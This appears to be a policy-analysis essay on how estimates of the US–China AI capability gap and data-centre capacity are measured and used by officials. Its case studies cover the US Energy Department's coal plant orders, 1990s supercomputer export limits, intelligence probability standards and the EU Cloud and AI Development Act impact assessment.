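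CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that each extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 13 times as high.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. But CAISI placed V4 closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

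The choice of benchmarks explains most of this disagreement. In CAISI's tests, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths benchmarks and one of the two science ones. It scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench (44% against 60%), on abstract reasoning (46% against 63%) and on a cybersecurity benchmark (32% against 46%, partly estimated from a subset of tasks). DeepSeek's report did not feature those three tests. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that favoured V4, or V4's training data may have included some of the public questions. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them for their results.

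CAISI's method still involves judgement. It gave each subject equal weight, so the single abstract-reasoning benchmark counted for a fifth of the total, as much as all three maths benchmarks together. PortBench is private to keep it out of training data, so outsiders cannot rerun it. CAISI gave 95% ranges for the scores but none for the eight-month gap.

In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. These results are weak evidence that China has narrowed the gap from eight months to six since May. They list no abstract-reasoning test, one of the areas where DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored about the same on PortBench.

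Later that month, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity. The testers asked models to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) for 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The testers gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider range than other models' scores because it was based only on this benchmark.

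They also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The average is a fair way to rank models, but the one success matters more to anyone defending a network, because an attacker can keep trying.

The stated error can also be too small. In this assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the exploit benchmark. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored the same model at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference is nearly three times that error, which suggests that the set-up had changed.

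### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, June 2025 | AI models, apparently R1 with o1 | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 Pro on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro in five subjects | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 |
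| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

The last row comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which also reports that tighter American rules could widen the gap to nine months.

Timing accounts for some of the variation, because companies release models every few weeks or months and the gap jumps with each release. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By September it was ninth, behind newer American models, so a briefing written in July would have been accurate for only a few weeks.

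Analysts also use different methods to measure the gap in months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three. An analyst can count back to the leading model that scored just above the Chinese one, count back to the one that scored just below it, or fit a trend line through each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. The first method gives a shorter gap than the second.

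A 0.6-point revision to one model's score can change the estimated gap by months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.60 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, has 144.03 points in one of Epoch AI's tables and 144.63 in another. If the gap is counted back to the most recent leading model with a lower score than DeepSeek-V3.2, the first table puts it at about eight months, measured from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second puts it at more than 11 months, measured from o1.

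A trend line avoids such jumps but keeps the uncertainty in the scores. Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out the same month, gives:

(152.0 − 144.6) ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.53 years, or about 6 months

DeepSeek-V3.2's range is 141.0 to 147.2. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap could be from 3 to 12 months. Sacks's range, Epoch AI's average and CAISI's eight-month estimate all overlap with that 3-to-12-month range, so the published estimates conflict less than they appear to.

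The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models is easy to mistake for the US–China gap because many leading open models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The same comparison gives an average gap of 8 points in capability score, which would be about seven months at the frontier's trend of 14 points a year. The four-month figure may be lower because the frontier moved faster than its trend in 2026, or because a few large jumps shortened the count.

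Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, or near parity. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. The size of a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 5% less than GPT-5.2 on the ECI, which amounts to a gap of about six months. DeepSeek V4 scored 37% less than GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, but that gap amounts to only about eight months.

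Most of these estimates also cover only released models. If American companies keep stronger models for internal use than Chinese companies do, the gap between the laboratories is wider than the gap between their released models.

### Scores in official statements

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, wrote online that CAISI's report showed Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". He did not mention that the testers had called their assessment preliminary or that it covered only cybersecurity. His conclusion was probably right, since Artificial Analysis also ranked two American models ahead of Kimi K3 that month, but its general index put Kimi K3 much closer to the lead than the cyber tests did.

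Time horizons have reached governments mainly through the International AI Safety Report, a research survey supported by many countries. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the report. The summary of the 2026 edition states, without giving a range, that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. That is much shorter than METR's headline figures, probably because "reliably" refers to an 80% success rate. An official who read both figures without considering success rates might think one of them was wrong.

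UK AISI has applied the same idea to cyberattacks. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The headline finding gave no indication of uncertainty other than the word "roughly". Over two years, task length would grow 8-fold if it doubled every eight months, 16-fold if it doubled every six, and about 5-fold if it doubled every ten.

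The size of the American lead has also entered the debate over whether to slow AI development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries. By that argument, a three-month lead and a 12-month lead would justify very different policies, and the ranges for the December 2025 models are consistent with either. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

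## Why officials act on data they know to be weak

Officials often have to choose a policy while the evidence still supports opposite ones, as with the size of the American lead in AI. They may act on weak evidence because waiting would do harm, because nobody has better data, because they would make the same decision whichever estimate in the range was right, or because the estimate supports a choice they have already made. Each reason should leave different evidence in the record.

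| Reason | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting is costly | An estimate of the harm from delay and a date for looking again | Renewals that ignore what officials have learned since |
| No better data exist | Requests to the people who might hold better records | Better figures that officials had and did not use |
| The decision is the same across the range | Calculations for the low and high ends | Calculations for one central figure only |
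| The number is convenient | A decision older than the number, or a justification that keeps changing while the decision doesn't | Officials changing course when the number changes |

Several reasons can apply at once, and officials are unlikely to write down the last one.

### What better information is worth

Decision theorists put a value on learning the truth before choosing:

expected value of perfect information = expected payoff of choosing after learning the truth − expected payoff of the best choice now

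This is the most any study could be worth, because real studies leave some doubt. The numbers in the two examples below are invented.

Suppose a government can spend $20 million on a programme that stops 10% of chip smuggling, and it values each stopped chip at $30,000. Analysts think smugglers bring in either 10,000 or 400,000 chips a year. At 10,000, the programme stops 1,000 chips, for a net gain of $10 million. At 400,000, it stops 40,000 chips, for a net gain of $1.18 billion. Although the high estimate is 40 times the low one, learning the true number first would be worth nothing here, because the government would run the programme either way.

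Suppose a government must decide whether to keep an old power plant open for another year. Keeping it open costs $200 million. If the plant closes and demand from data centres turns out to be high, power cuts will cost $500 million.

| Choice | Cost if demand is high (30% chance) | Cost if demand is low (70% chance) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plant open | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
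| Close it | $500 million | $0 | $150 million |
| Learn the truth, then choose | $200 million | $0 | $60 million |

Closing the plant is the better choice now, and perfect information would be worth $90 million (150 − 60). If the chance of high demand were 50%, closing would have an expected cost of $250 million, and the government should keep the plant open. The better choice changes at 40%, so forecasters who put the chance at 30% and 50% would give opposite advice.

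A realistic study is worth less than $90 million. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether demand is high or low. It would predict high demand 38% of the time, and the government would then pay $200 million to keep the plant open. It would miss high demand 6% of the time, at a cost of $500 million. The expected cost is 0.38 × 200 + 0.06 × 500 = $106 million, so the study is worth $44 million. If waiting for it would cost more than that, the government should act on the weak forecast.

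The government may also be able to delay the decision. If running the plant for three months costs $50 million and the government will know the truth by then, the expected cost is 50 + 0.3 × 150 = $95 million. That is better than closing the plant now or committing to the full year, but it works only if someone investigates during those three months.

### Incredible certitude

These calculations need a probability, and the evidence may not support one. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticises analysts who base exact predictions on implausibly strong assumptions. He argues that stronger assumptions produce more precise conclusions but make them less credible.

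One of Manski's examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what US bills will cost. In March 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health-care reform would cut the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range for that total, although the result depended on how employers, insurers and patients would react to a large, complicated law. Manski calls this conventional certitude, a prediction that people generally accept as accurate but that may not be. He also describes two studies of cocaine policy from the 1990s that disagreed about whether to spend money on drug treatment or on stopping supply. A committee he chaired found that neither study was a sound basis for policy.

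The convention of reporting a single figure has some advantages. Legislators who share one official figure can argue about the bill instead of the forecast, and busy people often want a single number. Manski retells a possibly apocryphal story in which an economist gives President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle. But someone who sees only a single number can't tell whether the range includes the point where the best choice changes.

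Officials can also choose without a probability. Manski often uses a rule called minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst mistake is smallest. In the power plant example, closing the plant when demand is high costs $300 million more than keeping it open, and keeping it open when demand is low costs $200 million more than closing it. An official using minimax regret would therefore keep the plant open, while one minimising expected cost at a 30% chance of high demand would close it. An official who has only a range can still defend a decision, but that decision may depend on which rule they use.

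### The evidence dilemma

Governments may have to decide about advanced AI before anyone can measure the harm they want to prevent. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, called this the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to limit the damage. The report describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance on safeguards that new evidence of risk would trigger, or developers can be required to show that a model is safe before they release it.

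Other researchers want stronger evidence before governments regulate. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Dawn Song and others, argues that policy should follow from a scientific understanding of AI's risks. It emphasizes marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If a model only repeats what anyone can find online, restricting it does little for safety. The paper also calls for researchers and officials to work out which policies would suit which future conditions, so that governments can respond faster when evidence arrives.

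Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more specific objection in a 2024 essay on estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. They argued that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from, so their percentages are guesses that look more rigorous than they are. If that is right, putting such a percentage into the formulas above gives an answer no better than the guess.

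In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to calls for more evidence. They warned that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report on AI systems.

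The two sides could agree on many such rules, which cost little and are easy to repeal. They disagree more about expensive restrictions, where the main question is whether the harm would be reversible, and the evidence on that is also weak. Waiting would be reasonable if governments could repair the damage after the first serious incident, but if they couldn't, early action could be justified even when the risk is fairly unlikely.

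### One figure for data-centre demand

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the US Energy Department to develop a method for identifying regions at risk of power shortages. The department published its *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) on 7 July. It had to assume how much electricity demand data centres would add by 2030, so it drew on outside forecasts that ranged from 35 to 108 gigawatts (33 to 109 on the report's chart) and chose 50.

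The report calls this 50-gigawatt figure a midpoint and also says it reflects the median. Only the second description fits, because halfway between 35 and 108 is 71.5, while the median of the eight other figures on the chart is about 51. Six of those eight are scenarios from two organisations, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the department's own Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. McKinsey and S&P supply one each. Averaging each organisation's scenarios before taking the median still gives about 51, so 50 was a fair central figure. The report also says that 50 matches EPRI's central projection, but EPRI's medium scenario on the chart is 38 gigawatts.

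It is less clear what the 50 gigawatts measures. The chart and the summary describe the forecasts as additional demand, but the explanation of the method describes them as demand in 2030. In the model, the 50 gigawatts is an increase. If it were the total for 2030, the increase would be only about 31 gigawatts, because the department assumed that data centres used 166 terawatt-hours in 2023, or about 19 gigawatts on average.

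The department acknowledged the uncertainty but published its main results for a single level of demand, which it said avoided double counting and kept the regional models consistent. These are reasonable modelling concerns, but the range of forecasts was large compared with the shortage the study found. Even if no power plants closed, the study calculated that the country would need about 23 gigawatts of perfectly reliable extra capacity by 2030. Forecasts of the demand added by data centres ran from 15 gigawatts below the department's assumption to 58 gigawatts above it. The effect on the shortage would depend on where the data centres were, but it could easily have been large.

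The study's best-known finding was that the risk of power outages could rise a hundredfold by 2030, from an average of 8.1 hours a year with too little power in the current system to 817.7. This scenario assumed that all 104 gigawatts of announced plant closures would happen but that companies would complete only the new projects that were already well advanced. With no closures, the figure was 269.9 hours, still 33 times the current level. According to the report, grid operators would not let data centres cause such outages, and the shortfall represents data centres that could not connect. In the accompanying fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2025) still warned of a significant increase in outages, citing demand from AI and blaming plant closures on a "radical green agenda".

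### Emergency orders for a Michigan coal plant

The emergency orders began before the study, so it cannot have prompted the first of them. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require power plants to run during an emergency. On 23 May 2025, six weeks before the study appeared, the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available for 90 days. The plant had been due to close about a week later.

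The department did quote the study in its next order for the plant, on 20 August. Several states and environmental groups objected, and the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) replied that the August order "did not purport to rely upon this methodology". But the department had described the methodology as a way to guide federal interventions, and its statement on a renewed order, reposted by Electric Energy Online (2026), repeated the hundredfold figure. The study therefore helped the department justify the later orders in public, but it was not their only basis. The August order also cited a survey by the regional grid operator, MISO, and its member states. The survey projected a shortage of 1.4 gigawatts in summer 2027, growing to 8.2 gigawatts by 2030.

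The department's best argument was that waiting would do harm. Government lawyers stressed that closing a plant is permanent, according to Utility Dive. The department added that a secretary who had to wait until a blackout was imminent could do little to prevent it, because new plants take months or years to build. Officials face the same evidence dilemma with AI. As in the invented example, a short order could make sense to allow time for a better forecast.

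That argument gets weaker with each renewal. The department issued its seventh order for Campbell in November 2026, and the owner, Consumers Energy, said it had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order*).

A lack of better data does not explain the orders. According to the study itself, utilities and grid operators had information that could improve its analysis, and a federal form for collecting such information no longer existed. This was a real problem for a national study, but MISO and Michigan's regulators had already examined this plant. According to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), they had approved its closure after finding that the replacement sources would be reliable and would more than make up for the lost power.

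The study also could not show that keeping Campbell open was right across the range of demand forecasts, because it did not test demand above or below 50 gigawatts. It found no shortage in MISO's current system, and none in 2030 if no plants closed. It found a shortage if all 32 gigawatts of expected closures went ahead, but Campbell made up only about 1.5 gigawatts of that, or around 5%, and the study did not test the effect of closing a single plant.

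On 11 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the first Campbell order. According to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the department had cited a possible shortage in summer 2025, but the court held that the "mere possibility" of a shortage was not an emergency when the department gave no details of its likelihood, size or timing. The court also rejected a later argument that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, reasoning that states and grid operators handle such risks through ordinary planning. On 4 December, the judges refused to reconsider the ruling, according to Goldberg's *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (2026).

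The court ruled on the department's legal powers, not its motives. But the record contains some signs that officials used a number because it was convenient. The first order came before the study, and the justification changed from a summer shortage to a five-year risk. By November 2026 it had changed again, to a report on the previous winter's cold weather, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). An environmental lawyer told Grist, in *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*, that the emergency looked like a pretext for helping the coal industry. Officials who sincerely feared shortages and cited new evidence as it arrived could have acted the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how low the forecast risk of shortages must be for the department to let the plant close, and it does not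 appear to have said.

### Supercomputer export limits in the 1990s

Thirty years earlier, American officials had relied on a weak outside study to set limits on computer exports. The limits were measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A good personal computer in 1998 scored about 400. In January 1996, the Clinton administration let companies sell computers without a licence to countries such as China and Russia, up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers.

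The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned a study from Stanford University, which came out in November 1995. It concluded that American-made computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread for the government to control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. The civilian limit matched the 7,000 MTOPS forecast. The military limit was below all the study's figures, so an error in the forecast would not have changed it.

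Congress later asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine the decision. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had no empirical evidence for its conclusion that these computers could not be controlled. For example, the study suggested that machines became hard to track once between 200 and several thousand had been sold, and it never calculated what controlling them would cost. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when, according to the study, even computers twice as fast could not be controlled.

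The study was also supposed to assess how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes, but it described only American uses. Its principal author said the US government did not collect such data systematically, and the study recommended that the government start doing so. The Defense Department did not assess the threat either, because nobody had asked it to.

Some better data did exist. Scientists at the national laboratories and other officials had gathered information on how these computers could help countries design nuclear weapons, but the Commerce Department told GAO that nobody used it in the decision. The Energy Department finished its own study in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. The study found that China's nuclear programme had the most to gain, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

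GAO also collected better data on foreign suppliers. In less than a year, it contacted manufacturers and governments in several countries and concluded that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. The Commerce Department called this an outdated Cold War test, since buyers could get American machines through a global market. GAO measured what foreign companies would sell, while the Stanford study measured how far American computers had spread. The spread of American computers matters more for judging whether controls work, but it partly depends on how strictly the government enforces them.

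The record does not fully show why officials acted. The Commerce Department said that computing power was a secondary concern for many military uses, but when GAO asked for the research supporting this claim, it received nothing beyond the Stanford study. The Defense Department said the study was one of many sources. GAO reviewed all four sources that officials identified and found that officials consistently cited only the Stanford study in public. GAO also asked for the data and analyses used in the final discussions between departments, but the National Security Council refused to provide them.

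Later changes had some of the same problems. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), was much of the basis for raising the limits again in 1999. This time GAO found that the study and industry data generally supported the claims about availability. But the government still had not assessed how military use of the computers would affect national security, and wrote instead about the computer industry's economic importance.

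GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that in January 2002 President Bush raised the limit on computer exports to countries such as China and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration had predicted that computers this fast would be widely available by early that year, but GAO found in August that they were not. The error might have mattered little, because computers were improving so quickly that selling them a year or two early may do limited harm. Only an assessment of the military risk could have shown whether that was true, and it was also the part of the analysis most likely to reveal reasons not to raise the limits. The analyses in 1996 and 1999 both lacked one, which is the best evidence that officials used the availability figures to support a choice they had already made.

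## Stating uncertainty in official documents

American, British and EU officials already have written rules on disclosing when evidence is weak. They can follow these rules in full and still put the warning in an annex, where few of the people who quote an estimate will find it.

### Intelligence assessments

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards for written analysis by US intelligence agencies. It grew out of the reforms that followed the mistaken 2002 claims about Iraqi weapons. Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from a fixed list of terms, each with a numerical range.

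| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state the probability of an event separately from their confidence, which describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Because readers confuse the two, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources and separate what they know from what they assume.

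Here is an invented sentence about AI chips before an analyst applies the directive:

"Country A will install 1 million AI chips next year."

And after:

"Country A will likely install between 600,000 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents next year. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on one consultancy's guess at factory yields, which we could not check. We assume that Country A has no large stockpile of imported memory, and we would raise our estimate if we found evidence of one."

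The second version is much longer, but the reader learns what the number counts and how it could be wrong. "Likely" means that the analysts see a 20% to 45% chance that the true number is outside the range.

The probability terms in ICD 203 are broad, and some could mislead. For example, a 37% chance that a model exceeds the EU's compute threshold is "unlikely" under the directive. A busy official who reads that word might drop the matter, even though a 37% chance easily justifies a letter to the developer.

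Readers also tend to ignore the bands unless they can see them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle et al., 2019) tested the directive's terms on 924 people online. Without any guide, readers' interpretations matched the official bands 32% of the time on average. With the numbers in brackets after each term, the share rose to 66%. Putting the same numbers one click away or in a pop-up brought no substantial improvement.

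ICD 203 covers only the intelligence agencies. When Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips, he spoke for the Commerce Department, so it did not require him to describe his sources or say how confident he was.

### Published analysis in the United States and Britain

The Information Quality Act, a provision that Congress put into a spending bill in 2000, applies much more broadly. Under guidelines that the White House budget office issued in 2002, federal agencies must ensure that the information they publish is accurate, clear and unbiased. If the information is influential, qualified outsiders should be able to reproduce the analysis. An agency that cannot release its data must run especially rigorous checks and disclose what they were. This matters for AI estimates, many of which rely on paywalled research or anonymous sources.

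Anyone affected by an error can ask the agency to correct it and appeal if the agency refuses. For instance, a state regulator could have asked the Energy Department to stop calling 50 gigawatts the midpoint of forecasts that ranged from 35 to 108. But courts have mostly declined to enforce the guidelines, so the agency's decision is usually final. The guidelines also don't cover press releases, which journalists often quote.

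The Aqua Book is the British government's guide to producing sound analysis. The Treasury first published it in 2015, after modelling errors forced the government to cancel the award of a major rail franchise, and the government has since revised it. It gives separate duties to the official who commissions an analysis, the analysts who do it and the people who check it. The official must explain what decision the analysis is for, and the analysts must work out how uncertain the answer is and tell the official. The amount of checking should depend on what is at stake.

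An official who follows the Aqua Book's advice would ask whether any plausible error in an outside estimate could change the decision. This is a better test than whether the estimate comes from a reputable institute. But the Aqua Book is guidance, and outsiders can tell whether a department followed it only if the department publishes its analysis.

### The EU's review board

The EU's Better Regulation rules add a reviewer. Before the European Commission proposes a major law, its staff write an impact assessment comparing the options' likely costs and benefits. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission that includes members recruited from outside, reviews the draft. If the Board gives a negative opinion, the staff must revise and resubmit it. After a second negative opinion, they need political approval to continue. The Commission publishes the opinions with the proposal.

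The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, went through this process three times. The law would speed up permits for data centres and steer public bodies towards "sovereign" cloud services, which foreign governments cannot easily read data from or shut off.

### Where the capacity figures come from

According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the EU was on course for 12.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts less than it needed. Both numbers come from a study that the Commission bought from a group of firms led by the consultancy Technopolis. The consultants started from Data Center Map, a directory of commercial sites, and added sites from a survey of 100 companies and the publicly known sites of the largest cloud providers. They left out data centres that companies run for their own use, including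 most dedicated supercomputing facilities.

The European Commission acknowledges in the annexes that there is "no clear objective value" for the capacity already in place. No regulator publishes a consistent dataset for the whole EU. The directory gives a launch year for only about a third of its sites, so the consultants could not reconstruct how capacity had grown.

The demand figure, 15.3 gigawatts, rests largely on assumptions about how much companies spend on IT. Subtracting one estimate from another magnifies the error:

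gap = demand − capacity = 15.3 − 12.4 = 2.9 gigawatts

The Commission gives no margin of error for either figure. If each could be wrong by 10%, the gap between them could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5.7 gigawatts. All three of the study's growth scenarios start from 12.4 gigawatts, so they show uncertainty about future growth but not about the starting figure.

| Gigawatts in 2036 | Low growth | Central | High growth |
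|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 43 | 62 | 83 |
| Capacity | 31 | 42 | 60 |
| Gap, as published | 12 | 19 | 23 |

The Commission concludes that the EU faces a shortage in every scenario, but the study compares low demand only with low capacity, and high demand only with high capacity. This pairing is partly reasonable, because strong demand attracts investment. However, low capacity results from weak power grids that hold back construction, while low demand results from cautious company budgets, and either could happen alone. Low demand with central capacity would leave a shortage of just 1 gigawatt. Low demand with high capacity would produce a surplus of 17 gigawatts, and high demand with low capacity a shortage of 52.

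The European Commission's figures for 2030 are also inconsistent. It puts the gap between demand and capacity in the high-growth scenario at more than 13 gigawatts, but it gives demand of nearly 40 gigawatts and capacity of 33 for that scenario, a difference of only about 7.

The range for AI is wider than the range for data centres in general. The consultants estimated from their survey that about 12% of capacity in 2025, or 1.5 gigawatts, could handle dense AI workloads. They expect that share to reach 35%, 64% or 85% by 2036, depending on the scenario. Multiplying each share by the total capacity in that scenario gives about 11, 27 or 51 gigawatts, so the highest figure is more than four times the lowest. The published gap does not separate AI from other uses, partly because companies that rent out server space often don't know what their customers run.

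### Assumptions about what the law would do

The European Commission compared its options for data centres by assuming a growth rate for each. It assumed that capacity would grow by 12% a year without a new law, 13% with voluntary cooperation, 14% with fast-track permits run by the EU and 15% with fast-track permits run by national governments. The Commission preferred the last option, but part of that option's advantage came from the higher growth rate assumed for it.

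The 15% path matches the study's high-growth scenario, which also assumes enough investment in power grids that electricity no longer limits construction. Faster permits alone would not achieve this.

The Commission tested how sensitive the results were to some of its other assumptions. Its central estimate for the national fast-track areas is a net benefit of €11.9 billion over ten years, with a range from €6.2 billion to €18.9 billion. To get the range, it varied the time saved on each permit from 6 to 10 months, the share of new projects that use the areas from 30% to 70%, and its assumptions about staffing and energy efficiency. It does not list the growth rate among the assumptions it varied.

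Some of these ranges are useful. The estimate for guidelines on buying sovereign cloud services ranges from a small net cost to a net benefit, depending on the assumptions, and the Commission describes that result as having low robustness. Other entries needed another check. For guidelines on sustainable data centres, the table gives a central value of plus €5.8 million and a range from minus €3.6 million to minus €11.7 million. The accompanying text describes a net cost, so the central value is probably missing its minus sign.

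In the main report, the European Commission says the tests verify the "uncertainty range (confidence interval)" of its estimates. A confidence interval normally has a stated level, such as 95%, but the ends of this range are best and worst cases, chosen partly by judgement, with no probability attached.

### What the Board changed

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) rejected the first two drafts. It called the staff's first benefit-cost ratios "not plausible" and asked for modelling that others could verify and a sensitivity analysis of the variables that most influenced the projections. In its second opinion, it objected that assumptions the staff called arbitrary appeared to drive the results, and concluded that the draft did not adequately inform decision-making. It approved the third draft in May 2026, but asked that the main report reflect the uncertain cost of moving software to new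 cloud providers.

In response to these objections, the European Commission replaced its calculation of the gains from a larger European market share with a description in words. It also gathered new evidence on the price of sovereign services, including confidential bids in which they cost from 10% less to 12% more. It published a central figure of €86.3 billion for moving software, but called this an extreme case and added a smaller figure that it considered more plausible.

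The Board did not question the 12.4 gigawatts or the projected gap in its published comments. In its first opinion, it asked for a better analysis of why cloud capacity was insufficient, which takes the shortage for granted. It also sent technical comments directly to the staff, so it may have raised the matter privately. But in its published comments, the Board examined the costs and benefits of the measures much more closely than it examined how the shortage was estimated.

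### From the annex to the summary

The impact assessment has fewer warnings toward the front. The statement that no objective capacity figure exists is deep in the fourth annex. Another annex has a section headed "Evidence, sources and quality", which lists the consultations and the Technopolis study but does not assess the quality of either.

In the main report, the European Commission explains the source of the 12.4 gigawatts in a footnote. It puts the 2036 gap at 19 gigawatts in the text and gives the range of 12 to 23 in another footnote. The text also puts the EU's share of the world's data-centre capacity at 20%, without a caveat, although the Commission concedes in the annex that the figures for China, which a world share depends on, are inconclusive.

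The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) contains no capacity figure. It states that computing capacity is limited and that the package's benefits exceed its costs, but it mentions none of the weaknesses in the data. A minister who read only the summary could not misquote the 12.4-gigawatt figure, but would have no reason to ask how anyone had measured the shortage.

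By July 2025, the Commission had already announced its plan to triple capacity. The consultants did not present their final findings until November, so their study cannot have produced the target. The original plan allowed five to seven years, but the impact assessment gives a target of at least tripling capacity by 2030. In March, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2026) gave Parliament the same date. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a summary of the proposal, still gives five to seven years.

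Tripling 12.4 gigawatts gives about 37. Even with 15% annual growth, the Commission's own model projects only 33 gigawatts in 2030 and more than 37 in 2031. The preferred option therefore meets the original target but misses the stricter one.

Press reports also gave the central figures. The National reported 28 gigawatts for 2030, which matches the study's central scenario. The study's low and high scenarios are 24 and 33 gigawatts.

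### Export rules without a comment period

Outsiders can find these problems because the Commission published its workings. They usually can't do the same for US export rules. American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer the important ones, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from that procedure and from the usual court review of agency decisions. Many rules have taken effect under this exemption, including the January 2026 rule on H200 chips.

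There are good reasons for the exemption. Publishing a draft rule would give buyers time to stock up on the goods it would restrict. Chinese buyers stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before US controls took full effect, and a comment period would have given them longer. Officials may also be relying on intelligence that they cannot discuss without exposing its source, or negotiating with allies whose companies sell similar goods.

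The argument about speed is much weaker when a rule relaxes controls, as the H200 rule did, because buyers gain little by rushing to buy what will soon be easier to buy. Secrecy can still matter, but officials could often publish a range and say what it counts without revealing who supplied the estimate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can also take comments after it issues a rule. It did so with the AI Diffusion rule, and chip makers submitted objections. These comments come too late to shape the first version, but they put errors on the record while officials can still correct them.

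### Whether ranges damage trust

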